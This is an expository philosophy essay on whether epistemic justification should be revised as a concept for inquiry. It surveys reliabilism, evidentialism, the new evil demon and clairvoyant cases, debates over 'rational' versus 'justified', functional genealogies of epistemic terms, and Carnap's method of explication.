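# Should the concept of epistemic justification be revised for the purposes of inquiry?

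## Justified belief, and what it is to revise a concept

Epistemic justification is the good standing a belief has when someone holds it properly with respect to truth or evidence. A belief can be useful or morally good to hold and still lack this standing. For example, a sick scientist who believes, against all the medical evidence, that she will recover may live longer and make more discoveries as a result, but her belief is unjustified when she adopts it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have long treated justification as a large part of what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. They disagree about what justifies a belief, and some suspect that the concept itself is the problem.

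### The deceived believer and the clairvoyant

In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) asked readers to imagine that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made human perception, memory and inference unreliable. Everything seems to the victims just as it would if their faculties worked. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham tells the story with two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her psychological duplicate in another possible world, floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to find out.

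Lehrer and Cohen thought that Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's. In their view, justification is a matter of how well a person has pursued the goals of gaining truth and avoiding error, and improbable bad luck does not make someone who has pursued them well any less justified.

The other case comes from Laurence BonJour, whose 1980 version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for this belief. BonJour held that Norman's belief is not justified.

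People who share both of these verdicts tend to be internalists. Internalism is the view that justification depends only on factors within the believer's mind or perspective. A theory usually counts as internalist if it implies that the same things are justified for any two people who are internally exactly alike. Norma and Vicki are alike in this way, so on an internalist theory either both are justified or neither is. Some internalists count the whole of a person's mental life as internal, while others count only what the person can discover by reflection. Externalism is the opposing view that justification depends at least partly on outside factors. One such factor is enough, so a theory that requires both good reasons from the believer's own point of view and a faculty that in fact works is externalist.

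The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at it by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. Since even good reasoning will yield falsehoods from false premises, Goldman required processes that start from other beliefs to yield mostly true results only when those starting beliefs are true. The starting beliefs must themselves be justified. Whether a belief is justified therefore depends on its history, so someone who learned a fact from a good source can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the source, even if they can offer no reason for it.

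The simplest form of reliabilism reverses both internalist verdicts, implying that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified and Norman's belief is justified. Some reliabilists accept the result about Vicki, usually adding that she is rational and that internalists have mistaken her rationality for justification. Others try to count her beliefs as justified because her ways of forming them are reliable elsewhere, such as in the actual world or in "normal" worlds that match our general picture of how things work. Goldman proposed the normal-worlds version in 1986 and gave it up two years later. One reason was the possibility of creatures who detect clairvoyance waves as people detect light. Their beliefs look justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in the actual world or in any world we would call normal.

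Norman's case has been almost as difficult for reliabilists. Goldman had already recognized in 1979 that reliability alone was not enough for justification. If Jones's parents convincingly but falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are fabrications, and he keeps trusting those memories, the resulting beliefs seem unjustified even though his memory is reliable. Goldman therefore also required that the believer have no other reliable process available, such as the proper use of evidence he already has, that would have led him to drop the belief. This explains why Jones's beliefs are unjustified, but it is less clear that it explains Norman's case, because BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several later reliabilist replies fail and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, roughly the idea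 that a belief can lose its justification through doubts about its source.

Some philosophers accept this result. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot say why, but he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. Like Norman, Nour has a reliable sensitivity that she cannot vouch for, but many readers will be more willing to call her belief justified. BonJour's case may therefore be persuasive partly because clairvoyance is odd.

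Evidentialism is the view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, extended it to disbelief and suspension of judgement. Nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgement. On their view Norman's belief is unjustified, while people in worlds where the evidence is mostly misleading can still have justified beliefs by following it. One objection is that ordinary perception looks no better off than clairvoyance, since a person who sees a book does not usually argue that it is there. Feldman and Conee replied that the perceiver has a conscious experience as evidence, plus a lifetime of confirmation from the other senses and from other people, while Norman has no such confirmation.

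Most evidentialists are internalists, but a person can be an evidentialist without being an internalist. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. On that account, Norma has evidence that Vicki doesn't have, no matter how similar things seem to them.

### Having grounds and using them

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a person has good grounds for a belief with whether the person holds it because of those grounds. Feldman and Conee discuss an example of Hilary Kornblith's in which Alfred is justified in believing one claim, and in believing that if it is true then a second claim is true. But he distrusts that form of inference, and believes the second claim only because he likes the sound of the sentence.

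Feldman and Conee say that believing the conclusion is justified for Alfred, because it fits his evidence, but that his belief is not "well-founded", because he does not base it on that evidence. Many epistemologists draw the same distinction by saying that Alfred has propositional but not doxastic justification.

Goldman was mainly interested in beliefs that people already hold and how they came to hold them. He noticed that the word "justified" is also used in giving advice, as when an adviser tells a friend who is still making up her mind that she would be justified in believing something. The friend does not yet hold the belief, so the adviser cannot be talking about its causes. Goldman explained this second use in terms of the first. The friend is justified in advance if she could arrive at a justified belief by applying some reliable operation to her present state of mind. Feldman and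 Conee took the opposite approach and defined well-foundedness partly in terms of having fitting evidence.

A reliabilist and an evidentialist who seem to contradict each other may just be answering different questions. Feldman and Conee themselves thought that simple reliabilism was better understood as a theory of well-foundedness than as a theory of what they called justification. But this distinction doesn't resolve the whole dispute, because Norman bases his belief on no evidence and the two sides still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

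### A word, a concept and a property

Feldman and Conee were also "tempted" to say that anyone who approves of Norman's belief must have a different concept in mind. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* makes the same charge against internalists when it defends externalists against the demon case. It argues that internalists care about a subjective kind of justification and externalists about an objective kind, so Vicki is not a counterexample to anything externalists hold. Even Lehrer and Cohen accepted both kinds, allowing that a demon's victim is "personally" justified, relative to what she accepts, but lacks the "verific" justification that would survive the removal of her errors.

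To assess the charge, it helps to distinguish the word "justified" from the concepts it may express and the properties those concepts may pick out. In *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, Eklund cautiously suggests that a concept is, to a first approximation, a basic building block of thought, or the meaning that a word expresses. A property is a feature that things have, such as being green or having come from a reliable process. One word can express several concepts, and two words can express the same one. Stewart Cohen, in 1984, took "reasonable" and "rational" to be virtual synonyms of "justified", but several reliabilists, including Goldman, have said that their theories of justification are not theories of rational belief. If justification differs from epistemic rationality, the rationality of belief as such, then Vicki may need a separate verdict on each.

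Goldman's comparison with ethics shows why the property matters too. Utilitarians think that an action is right when it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. This is a claim about what makes actions right, and they need not think that it is also what "right" means. Goldman likewise wanted to explain what makes beliefs justified, not to give a synonym for "justified". He wanted to do so in terms that do not already assume any notion of good evidence or good reasons.

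Eklund also distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is roughly what someone believes about the subject. A student who reads Goldman and decides that Norman's belief is justified after all has changed her conception of justification. Whether her concept has also changed depends partly on how finely one divides concepts.

Epistemologists also seem to have been using different concepts. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, complained that it is usually unclear which concept an epistemologist means by "justified". On one concept he described, being justified in believing something means being permitted to believe it, as a chairman may be permitted to make a decision alone without being required to. Feldman and Conee treated a justified attitude as one that a person epistemically ought to have. Permission is weaker than obligation, so at least some of these writers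 were using the same word for different statuses. In 1985 Alston still judged one of the concepts best, but he later drew a more radical lesson from disputes like the one about the demon.

### Analysing a concept and engineering one

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to state what a concept already in use amounts to. Goldman attempted this for justification. He set out to capture ordinary standards, not to improve on them, and he left his theory vague where he found the ordinary notion vague. He thought that a belief-forming process need not be perfectly reliable, but that there was no precise answer to how reliable it must be.

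Goldman raised a problem for his theory in a footnote. A person might reach a conclusion by ten steps, each 90 per cent reliable. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the conclusion will be right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Yet each step passes Goldman's test, so the conclusion counts as justified. Goldman replied that his theory was not wrong about the ordinary notion, which people formed without noticing such problems. He added that anyone who wanted to do more than capture that notion might strengthen the principles.

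Taking up that offer would be conceptual engineering, which means evaluating, designing, improving or replacing concepts. One long-established form is explication, Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) divides the activity into three stages, as in building a bridge. Design is proposing a concept, perhaps by a definition or clear examples. Implementation is using the concept and getting other people to use it. Evaluation is working out how well it does its intended jobs. In practice the stages overlap, since the engineer returns to the design after a poor evaluation.

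Marriage is an example from outside epistemology. A reformer designs a concept of marriage that covers same-sex couples, and evaluates it by asking whether the law and social life would be more just if it replaced the older concept. To implement it, the reformer has to get courts, officials and ordinary speakers to apply the word "marriage" in the new way. The reformer could instead coin a new term, such as "civil union", but Chalmers points out that it would lack the legal roles and associations that give the old word its power. He considers implementation by far the hardest stage, because it requires other people to change how they talk.

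Reformers of "justified" can keep the word and change its meaning, or they can add a qualifier, as Lehrer and Cohen did with "personal" and "verific". A new concept doesn't have to replace the old one. Chalmers often prefers to keep both, for different purposes, and Eklund notes that people may also add a concept where there was none, or drop one without replacing it.

### What inquiry might want from a concept of justification

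Conceptual engineers need to know what a concept is for. Eklund mentions some defects, such as inconsistency, that might make a concept worse for almost any purpose, but often one concept is better than another only for a particular task. In inquiry, or finding things out, a concept of justification might have at least three tasks.

Several internalists argue from the need for guidance in deciding what to believe. They hold that if a person ought to respond in a certain way, she must be able to tell that she ought to, and Vicki cannot tell that her senses have failed. Williamson and others reply that hardly any rule passes this test. Even "do not go to bed angry" can fail it, because a person may be unsure whether he is angry. Perhaps not every theory of justification should offer guidance, either. Feldman and Conee said that their principle does not instruct anyone to believe anything.

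When we assess a belief that someone already holds, it matters whether we are evaluating the belief or the person. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man whose uncontrollable desire for attention makes him believe, with no evidence, that he is being spied on. He does not deserve blame for the belief, but it is still unjustified.

People also need to pick out informants, because most of what anyone knows comes from others. Someone who wants to know where the President is would do well to ask Norman, if they can learn about his track record. Vicki would be no use as an informant about her surroundings, however carefully she reasons. For this purpose, an informant's reliability matters much more than how things seem to them. A concept designed for picking out informants might therefore distinguish Norma from Vicki, while one designed for guidance might treat them alike.

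Some philosophers would keep the ordinary concepts of justified and rational belief and continue trying to understand them. Others would replace them with concepts designed for stated purposes, perhaps one for each. A third group would stop looking for a single concept of justification. Some in this group think several concepts are legitimate, while others think inquirers can assess beliefs for particular good features, such as fitting the evidence or coming from a reliable source, without deciding which of these is justification.

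## The case for keeping ordinary concepts

The most direct reason to keep an ordinary concept is that people understand it and may not understand its replacement. Stewart Cohen (2016), in *Theorizing about the epistemic*, thinks that epistemologists have already made this mistake. He traces much of the confusion about justified belief to the word "epistemic", which they use constantly and rarely define. People with no training in philosophy understand the question of whether an action is morally justified, even if they can't answer it. Cohen thinks that the same people would have no idea what "epistemically justified" means, though that is partly a matter for surveys. His argument runs roughly as follows:

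1. People can argue about what makes beliefs epistemically justified only if they know which property they are arguing about.
2. "Epistemic" is a technical term, so knowing English does not tell anyone which property this is.
3. Epistemologists must therefore explain the term, and their explanation must not assume that one of the competing theories is true.
4. Every explanation on offer assumes a disputed theory, is circular, or fails to pick out one property.
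5. Competent speakers already understand "rational" well enough to argue about which beliefs are rational.
6. So epistemologists should ask which beliefs are rational, and anyone who says that justification is something else has to explain what it is.

The fourth premise needs the most defence. Epistemologists often say that epistemic justification, unlike moral justification, has something to do with truth. If this means that justified beliefs must be true, it rules out justified false beliefs, which nearly everyone in the debate thinks are possible. If it means that most justified beliefs must be true, it settles without argument whether Vicki, the deceived believer in the vat, has justified beliefs. If it means that justified beliefs are probable on the evidence, it favours evidentialists over reliabilists. A looser phrase, such as "good standing with respect to truth or evidence", avoids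 taking sides only because it is vague.

Another suggestion is that a belief is epistemically justified when it serves the goal of gaining truth and avoiding error. Cohen imagines God offering someone many true beliefs, and no false ones, in return for believing whatever a ouija board spells out. She would have a practical reason to form those beliefs about what the board spells out, but no epistemologist would call them epistemically justified.

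Epistemic justification is hard to define as the kind of justification that knowledge requires, because some philosophers deny that knowledge requires justification, and those who accept it regard it as a substantive claim about knowledge, not a definition. Epistemologists also cannot define justification as whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck and so fall short of knowledge. The definition would have to exclude these cases, but the only clear description of them is that they are justified true beliefs that are not knowledge, so the definition would use the word it is meant to define.

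Everyone agrees that many beliefs based on perception, memory and inference are justified, but these beliefs are also rational, so pointing to them does not show how justification differs from rationality. Cohen compares this to inventing a word for what tables, chairs and desks have in common and then adding that it does not mean "furniture", which would leave nobody knowing what the word meant. He also doubts that epistemologists have given "epistemic" a meaning just by using it, because how they use it depends on their theories. And he thinks that if ordinary language had no way to describe the property, it would be hard to see why anyone should care about it.

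Alston eventually concluded that there is no single property of epistemic justification, because the term has no neutral definition. Cohen thinks this doesn't follow. Knowledge, causation and morality have no neutral definitions either, but philosophers can argue about them because they share the ordinary words. Unlike "epistemic justification", "rational belief" is an ordinary phrase.

Cohen's proposal has a drawback for anyone interested in inquiry. Some philosophers think that a belief can also be rational in a practical way, because holding it is beneficial, so Cohen offers to restrict the proposal to the kind of rationality that only beliefs can have. Looking for evidence is an action, so the restricted concept does not cover it. A parent who lets doctors treat a critically ill child without looking into the alternatives may be acting immorally, and someone who wants a safe car would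 be imprudent not to find out which models are safest. But if someone believes a claim on too little evidence, Cohen thinks that rationality requires her only to stop believing it, and that whether she should look for more evidence depends on what she wants or owes to others. Hartry Field and John MacFarlane, among others, hold that epistemic norms also cover gathering evidence. If they are right, Cohen's concept is too narrow for evaluating a whole inquiry.

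### Whether "rational" is any clearer

Jack Lyons, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Epistemic Justification*, agrees with Cohen that "epistemic justification" is a technical term, but thinks it is clearer than "rationality", which he calls "too squishy to theorize about in any serious way". His first reply is that Cohen has confused familiarity with clarity. A term is familiar if most speakers can easily attach some concept to it. It is clear if it is free of vagueness and ambiguity and people grasp it completely. Many mathematical terms are clear but unfamiliar, and many everyday terms are familiar but unclear. A person who hears "Is that belief rational?" may feel she understands the question when she has grasped only one of its possible meanings.

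Lyons then argues that "rational" has two uses, and that Cohen needs the less familiar one. Cohen's phrase "rationally justified" uses "rational" to name a domain, or a type of standard, just as "morally justified" and "legally justified" name moral and legal standards. In ordinary speech, however, "rational" names a status within a domain, and its opposite is "irrational". Lyons has never heard anyone except a philosopher call a belief "rationally justified". If he is right, Cohen has also coined a technical term, although it uses a familiar word.

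The new use produces some odd results. Lyons describes a friend who smokes and, to feel better about it, talks herself into believing that smoking does not cause cancer. The evidence is against her belief, and the belief harms her by keeping her smoking. Most philosophers would call it both epistemically and practically irrational. Cohen would have to call it "rationally irrational" and practically irrational, or use a longer phrase.

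More importantly, the two uses undermine Cohen's claim that it makes no sense to separate rational belief from justified belief. Cohen reasons that a rational belief is just a rationally justified one, so any other kind of justification would have to come from another, unexplained domain. Lyons replies that one domain may contain two statuses, much as one exam can have both a pass mark and a distinction mark. Relabelling the domain won't settle whether rational belief and justified belief are the same, which has to be investigated.

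Lyons suggests that being irrational differs from being unjustified, because "irrational" seems to be a graver criticism. As a first approximation, he counts a belief as irrational when the person knows something obviously incompatible with it, so that she should have known better. Suppose someone believes, without much confidence, that the next toss of a coin will be heads. She has no evidence that it won't be, so Lyons doesn't consider the belief irrational, but he doesn't consider it justified either. Similarly, he holds that many of Vicki's beliefs are unjustified, but he needn't call her irrational, because nothing she knows counts against them.

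The coin example is not decisive. Someone who knows that a coin is fair also knows that heads is no more likely than tails, and many people would say she should have known better than to believe the coin will land heads. Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, would agree. Lyons replies that they are not using "irrational" in its ordinary sense. Vicki is a better example for him, since it would be strange to tell her she should have known better.

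Lyons also thinks the third premise requires too much neutrality. If a claim stopped being neutral whenever an ingenious philosopher managed to deny it, hardly any claim would qualify. He tells his own students that justification is what distinguishes knowledge from a lucky guess, and that beliefs based on good evidence have it even when they are false. He does not believe that all justification comes from evidence, but the students still learn what he is talking about, and they can keep talking about it after they give up that description.

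People can learn a word from an inaccurate description, but only if there is a single property for them to identify, and well-supported beliefs have many good features in common. Lyons accepts that the concept may start out rough and expects epistemologists to make it more precise as they build their theories. Psychologists did something similar with perception. The everyday concept requires that the perceiver is conscious of what she perceives and that it is really there. They dropped both requirements because a broader concept explained more. Lyons treats fit with ordinary thought as one merit among several, along with precision and fit with other good theories. He therefore has no objection in principle to revision, and his argument is no longer a defence of ordinary concepts.

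Linguistic evidence also suggests that "rational" and "justified" differ in meaning. Robert Weston Siscoe, in *Belief, Rational and Justified*, describes Frank, who watched his basketball team win, and Joe, who heard about it from a co-worker. Both are justified and rational in believing that the team won. Frank is more justified than Joe, but it sounds wrong to say that he is more rational. Siscoe explains this by comparing "rational" to "empty", which has a natural maximum, and "justified" to "tall", which does not. Someone can say that Joe is completely justified and Frank even more so, but it is contradictory to say that a belief is completely rational and could have been more rational.

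This is a problem for Cohen's 1984 claim that the words are virtual synonyms. It doesn't prove that rational beliefs and justified beliefs are different things, because two words with different meanings can refer to the same property. Siscoe concludes only that people who equate the two now have the burden of proof. He also doesn't rebut Cohen's complaint about the word "epistemic", and *What Does "Epistemic" Mean?* (2016) supports that complaint. It argues that philosophers use the word sometimes for what relates to knowledge and sometimes for what relates to belief, and it is sympathetic to dropping the word.

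McGrath (2016), in *Cohen on 'Epistemic'*, thinks the trouble comes less from the word "epistemic", which Cohen blames, than from non-technical words such as "justification" and "ought", and from the general difficulty of explaining normativity, which is what makes some responses correct or required and others not. If so, switching to "rational" will not help much, since "rational" is normative too. Kate Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, describes one such difficulty, which choosing a more familiar word would not avoid. People ordinarily assume that epistemic criticism bears on what someone ought to believe, all things considered, and Nolfi argues that two popular kinds of explanation fail to vindicate that assumption fully.

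### Apparent reasons and objective reasons

A philosopher who separates justification from rationality can also answer Cohen directly by explaining how they differ. Kurt Sylvan does this in *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified*, using a distinction from the study of reasons for action. Suppose a glass of lemonade contains arsenic, but nobody could tell. The arsenic is an objective reason not to drink the lemonade, but a guest who drinks it is not irrational. If the lemonade is harmless but appears to contain arsenic, drinking it may be irrational. Rationality therefore depends on apparent reasons, which may or may not be real.

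Justification can't depend on every objective reason, because many of them are hidden from everyone. Sylvan ties it to the objective reasons that a person possesses, and one of his examples shows how these differ from apparent reasons. Benedict has promised to collect Margaret from the airport tomorrow. He doesn't know that maniacs will surround his house tonight with an impenetrable force field. He knows about his promise, and it still appears to be a reason to plan the trip. But since he can't go, Sylvan argues, the promise is not an objective reason to plan it, so the plan is rational but not justified.

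Sylvan applies this to belief using the idea of a competence. An archer keeps her ability to hit the target even when a trickster's gusts of wind blow her arrows off course. In the same way, Vicki keeps her ability to recognise good evidence, and she responds sensibly to how things appear. But in her world appearances don't indicate how things are, so they give her apparent reasons and no objective ones. Sylvan concludes that her beliefs are rational but not justified. Norman, the clairvoyant, doesn't have even an apparent reason for his belief about the President. On Sylvan's account a person cannot be justified without being rational, so Norman's belief is neither. Sylvan therefore agrees with the reliabilists about Vicki and with their critics about Norman.

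This is the kind of account that Cohen asked for, and it isn't an ad hoc way to rescue reliabilism, since philosophers of law draw a similar line between a justification and an excuse. Suppose someone strays on to the set of an action film and defends himself against what looks like a real attack. John Gardner thinks he has an excuse, because he had every reason to believe he was in danger, but no justification. Internalists may still object to Sylvan's use of the word "justified", since many of them think that Vicki's beliefs are entirely proper and that she needs no excuse. But that is a disagreement about which feature to call "justification". An inquirer might want to talk about both features, and "rational" is the ordinary name for only one of them.

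### Asking what a concept is for

Even if Cohen is right that people understand "rational", that does not show the concept is a good one, since people once understood "witch" too. A stronger case for keeping the concept of rationality would show that it is useful.

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig developed a method for finding out what a concept does. He asked why people would want a concept of knowledge before asking what its exact conditions are. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, explain that he began by imagining a small, cooperative community whose members have different skills and depend on one another for information. Someone at the top of a tree can tell whether a tiger is coming, but the people on the ground can't, so they need a way to pick out good informants. A good informant has to be honest, within reach, understandable,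 convincing, and likely enough to be right for the present needs of the people asking. Those people must also be able to recognise a good informant, for instance by noticing who is up the tree.

Craig then asked how the concept would change as life became more complex. People start to recommend informants to others, who may have more at stake and so need a better informant. The standard therefore rises until it requires someone who would be right whatever the inquirer's circumstances. A very demanding inquirer would not accept someone who was right by luck. People also begin to apply the concept when nobody present needs the information. The result is close to the concept of knowledge.

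Kusch and McKenna compare Craig's account, which he did not offer as history, to a scientific model. Such a model simplifies and even distorts its subject but can still make correct predictions. The main test is whether it yields the concept people actually have. Craig argued that his account explains why both reliable methods and good reasons seem important to knowledge, and why every proposed definition of knowledge has counterexamples.

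### Why people call beliefs irrational

In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations* (2012), Sinan Dogramaci asks the same sort of question about the word "irrational", which he treats as roughly equivalent to "unjustified" in ordinary conversation. He assumes that inquirers ultimately want true beliefs about the subjects that interest them, so criticising beliefs is useful only if it helps them get such beliefs. It is then puzzling that many people call Norman's belief irrational although they know that his clairvoyance works, and call Vicki's beliefs rational although they know that nearly all of them are false.

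Dogramaci argues that when people criticise a belief as irrational, their real target is a rule for getting from grounds to beliefs, even though they mention only the belief and may not be able to state the rule. For example, a gambler might be criticised for believing after every run of losses that his luck is about to turn. If he drops this belief tonight and forms another just like it tomorrow, he hasn't responded to the criticism. The grounds of a belief matter too, since disbelief in global warming can be irrational in an adult but rational in the adult's very young and sheltered child.

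The next step in the argument is that people generally endorse the rules they follow, and their criticism pushes others towards those rules, because criticism stings and praise is pleasant. This works even when the person criticised is absent. If someone tells a friend that Smith's belief is irrational, the friend learns to avoid Smith's way of thinking, and if the friend thinks as Smith does, the remark is a tactful way to criticise the friend.

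Dogramaci insists that this is not a way of reasoning with the friend. Evidence can persuade someone to stop trusting a particular newspaper, but he thinks it cannot change her most basic rules of reasoning. Someone who jumps to conspiracy theories from a handful of facts, for example, has rules for generalising that are not cautious enough, and she would presumably apply the same rules to any new evidence. On his view, changing such rules takes social pressure, which is why he thinks a purely descriptive word such as "unreliable" could not replace "irrational".

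Since everyone puts this pressure on everyone else, the community moves towards shared rules. Dogramaci allows that there are other causes, and that people may be born with some of the rules, but even then criticism can help them to follow the rules correctly. Shared rules make testimony much more useful. Suppose a colleague reports a conclusion without giving her evidence. A listener who knows that they share rules can infer that he would have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence, so if he trusts his own rules, he can trust her report. Each person becomes what Dogramaci calls an "epistemic surrogate" for the others. One can look where the others are not looking, or work through a proof they have no time for, and nobody has to store or pass on all the evidence. Dogramaci calls this view "epistemic communism".

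It also explains the verdict on Norman. People could learn to rely on his clairvoyance, but only after someone had checked many of his reports against independent information. Vetting every informant like this would be extremely inefficient. Trusting people by default takes less effort, but it is possible only if they mostly follow the common rules, so people criticise Norman for departing from them. They can still benefit from his clairvoyance, because once they tell him that his visions are reliable, he can use them as evidence in the normal way. Vicki already follows the common rules, but her experiences are misleading. She needs better information, which criticism would not supply.

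A defender of the ordinary concept can use Dogramaci's view against some reformers. Someone who cares about truth might want to replace "rational" with a concept that tracks reliability, so that Norman is evaluated favorably and Vicki unfavorably. If Dogramaci is right, this reform would change two verdicts that only look like mistakes, and it would weaken a practice that allows people to trust each other with little effort.

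Dogramaci's account depends on claims about human psychology that he supports mostly by appealing to common sense. He cites a finding that people notice biases in others more easily than in themselves, which suggests that outside criticism can be valuable. But the finding doesn't show that criticism makes people converge, and political arguments within families give some reason to doubt that it does. Another problem is that free riders can benefit from other people's trustworthy testimony without taking the trouble to follow the common rules or criticise those who don't. In *Epistemic Evaluations*, Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015) discuss a critique of Dogramaci by Nicholas Tebben and John Waterman that takes its title from this problem.

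### Whether a replacement could do the same job

Dogramaci argues that testimony would lose credibility if words like "rational" and "irrational" disappeared and nothing replaced them. If he is right, people need some words of this kind. But he compares the present concept only with having none, so his argument does not show that it is better than the new concept a reformer would put in its place.

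Dogramaci himself doubts that the function of evaluating beliefs favours the rules people now have. He discusses Rami, who can infer Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously hard result, from an elementary axiom in a single step. The inference is valid and comes as naturally to him as the simplest deductions do to everyone else, but many people would be inclined to call his conclusion irrational. A community could replace some of the usual deductive rules with ones like Rami's and be just as reliable, so its members could trust one another just as much. Dogramaci is therefore drawn to the view that people promote their current rules by arbitrary convention, provided that evaluating beliefs has no other function.

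Arbitrary conventions can still be worth keeping. It doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right, but switching is expensive, and dangerous if some people switch before others. Similarly, a reformer has to allow for a period in which people follow different rules and can trust each other less. This is less of a problem if the new concept is meant for a group with its own training, such as statisticians, who can hold each other to a special standard without changing how everyone else talks.

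Agreement is also not enough to make testimony trustworthy. If a community shares bad rules, its members will trust each other's mistakes. Dogramaci assumes that people are rational to believe their own rules are reliable, because otherwise they would face general scepticism. But some rules are more reliable than others. Ordinary standards, for example, seem to allow Goldman's long chains of inference, in which every step is fairly reliable but the conclusion is probably false. A community would have more trustworthy testimony if it agreed on a stricter standard for long chains, so the function Dogramaci describes gives its members a reason to change their rules.

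Kusch and McKenna answer seven objections to Craig's method. One is that talk of knowledge has functions besides the one Craig proposes, such as telling people that they can stop inquiring or identifying what they can safely act on. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept may have several functions, like a Swiss Army knife, and that nobody has yet developed the rival proposals as fully as Craig developed his. This is a fair defence of Craig, but it does little to support keeping the present concept. If "rational" has several functions, separate concepts may serve some of them better, even if a single concept is convenient.

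Mikkel Gerken objects that many remarks about knowledge don't serve Craig's function. When two friends agree that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun, neither is looking for an informant about the Earth. Kusch and McKenna suggest that such remarks can describe who was a good informant in the past, and that the function need only explain why people have the concept in the first place. If that is all it explains, a reformer could change how people use the concept in the other cases without affecting its original function.

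Hilary Kornblith thinks knowledge is a natural kind, like water or aluminium, because scientists who study animal behaviour use it to explain how animals meet their needs. He thinks epistemologists should pay little attention to everyday concepts of knowledge or justification, just as chemists pay no attention to the everyday concept of water. Kusch and McKenna answer that different sciences may study different kinds of knowledge. Sociologists, for example, may count as knowledge whatever a group collectively accepts. This answer is compatible with Craig's project, but it implies that a concept's everyday function does not determine which concept a given science should use.

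Another objection is that Craig's imaginary community is a fiction. Miranda Fricker has warned that stories of this kind can be a "blank canvas" for a philosopher's own preferences. Kusch and McKenna reply that philosophers can check, as with other models, whether the story is plausible and whether it leads to a concept like the one people have. But a model that must reproduce the existing concept can't show that this concept is the best available, because leading to a better one would count against the model.

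Kusch and McKenna accept that Craig's aims are mainly descriptive, and that his method explains people's judgements without establishing what they should think. They suspect the method may undermine the idea that existing standards match a single correct set. McPherson and Plunkett, in *Conceptual Ethics, Meta-Epistemology and The Foundations of Epistemic Normativity*, distinguish the conceptual ethics of epistemology from normative and metaepistemic inquiry, and argue that each project has its own conditions for success. An explanation of why people call beliefs irrational can succeed completely without showing that they should keep doing so in the same way.

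Dogramaci's account does provide two requirements for a replacement. It would have to carry enough social force to influence how people reason, and people would have to be able to apply it without first investigating each other's track records. "Unreliable" seems to meet neither requirement. But a reformer could meet both by keeping the word "irrational", with its force as a criticism, and persuading people to apply it to long chains of shaky inferences.

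## Carnap's explication and its use in epistemology

Anyone who wants to replace "justified" or "irrational" needs a way to tell a good replacement from a bad one. Rudolf Carnap offered one in 1950, in a chapter on explication that later appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). He called the old, inexact concept the explicandum and its more exact replacement the explicatum.

An explication starts with an informal account of which concept someone has in mind. Someone explicating "salt" might say that she means the stuff people put on food, not the wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. With "true", she might say that she means the word as it applies to statements, not as in "a true friend". Her account is clear enough if other people can predict how she would apply the word in most simple cases. Carnap thought that philosophers often skipped this step and started answering questions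 like "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" before checking that they all meant the same thing.

The next step is to give exact rules for using the explicatum, often as a definition. For kitchen salt, the explicatum could be sodium chloride, which connects the concept to the rest of chemistry.

### Four requirements, and what happened to "fish"

Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum:

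1. Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they have used the explicandum, although considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: its rules of use are exact enough to give it a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many universal truths, which are laws of nature if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
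4. Simplicity: its definition, and the laws that mention it, are as simple as the other requirements permit.

Carnap's main example was "fish". The word once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called "piscis" to avoid confusion. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout their lives, which leaves out whales and seals. In Carnap's view, zoologists changed a rule of language, although discoveries about animals prompted the change, so people who had called whales fish were not wrong about whales.

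The zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that still included whales, and it would have been closer to the old one. But it would also have grouped animals by living in water, the feature that made the old concept unhelpful to zoologists. Animals that live in water have little else in common, so there are few general truths to state about them, whereas piscis have much more in common. This is why fruitfulness may outweigh similarity to the old concept.

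Carnap didn't think that an explication could be true or false. The old concept of fish was too vague to determine exactly what should replace it, whereas "What is 3 times 5?" is an exact question with an exact answer. People can ask only how satisfactory an explicatum is and whether another would be better, which depends on what they want it for. A government that taxes everything its boats catch might reasonably want a concept of fish that still covers seals. Facts that nobody can choose, such as how much the animals with gills have in common, still matter because they affect how useful each concept is.

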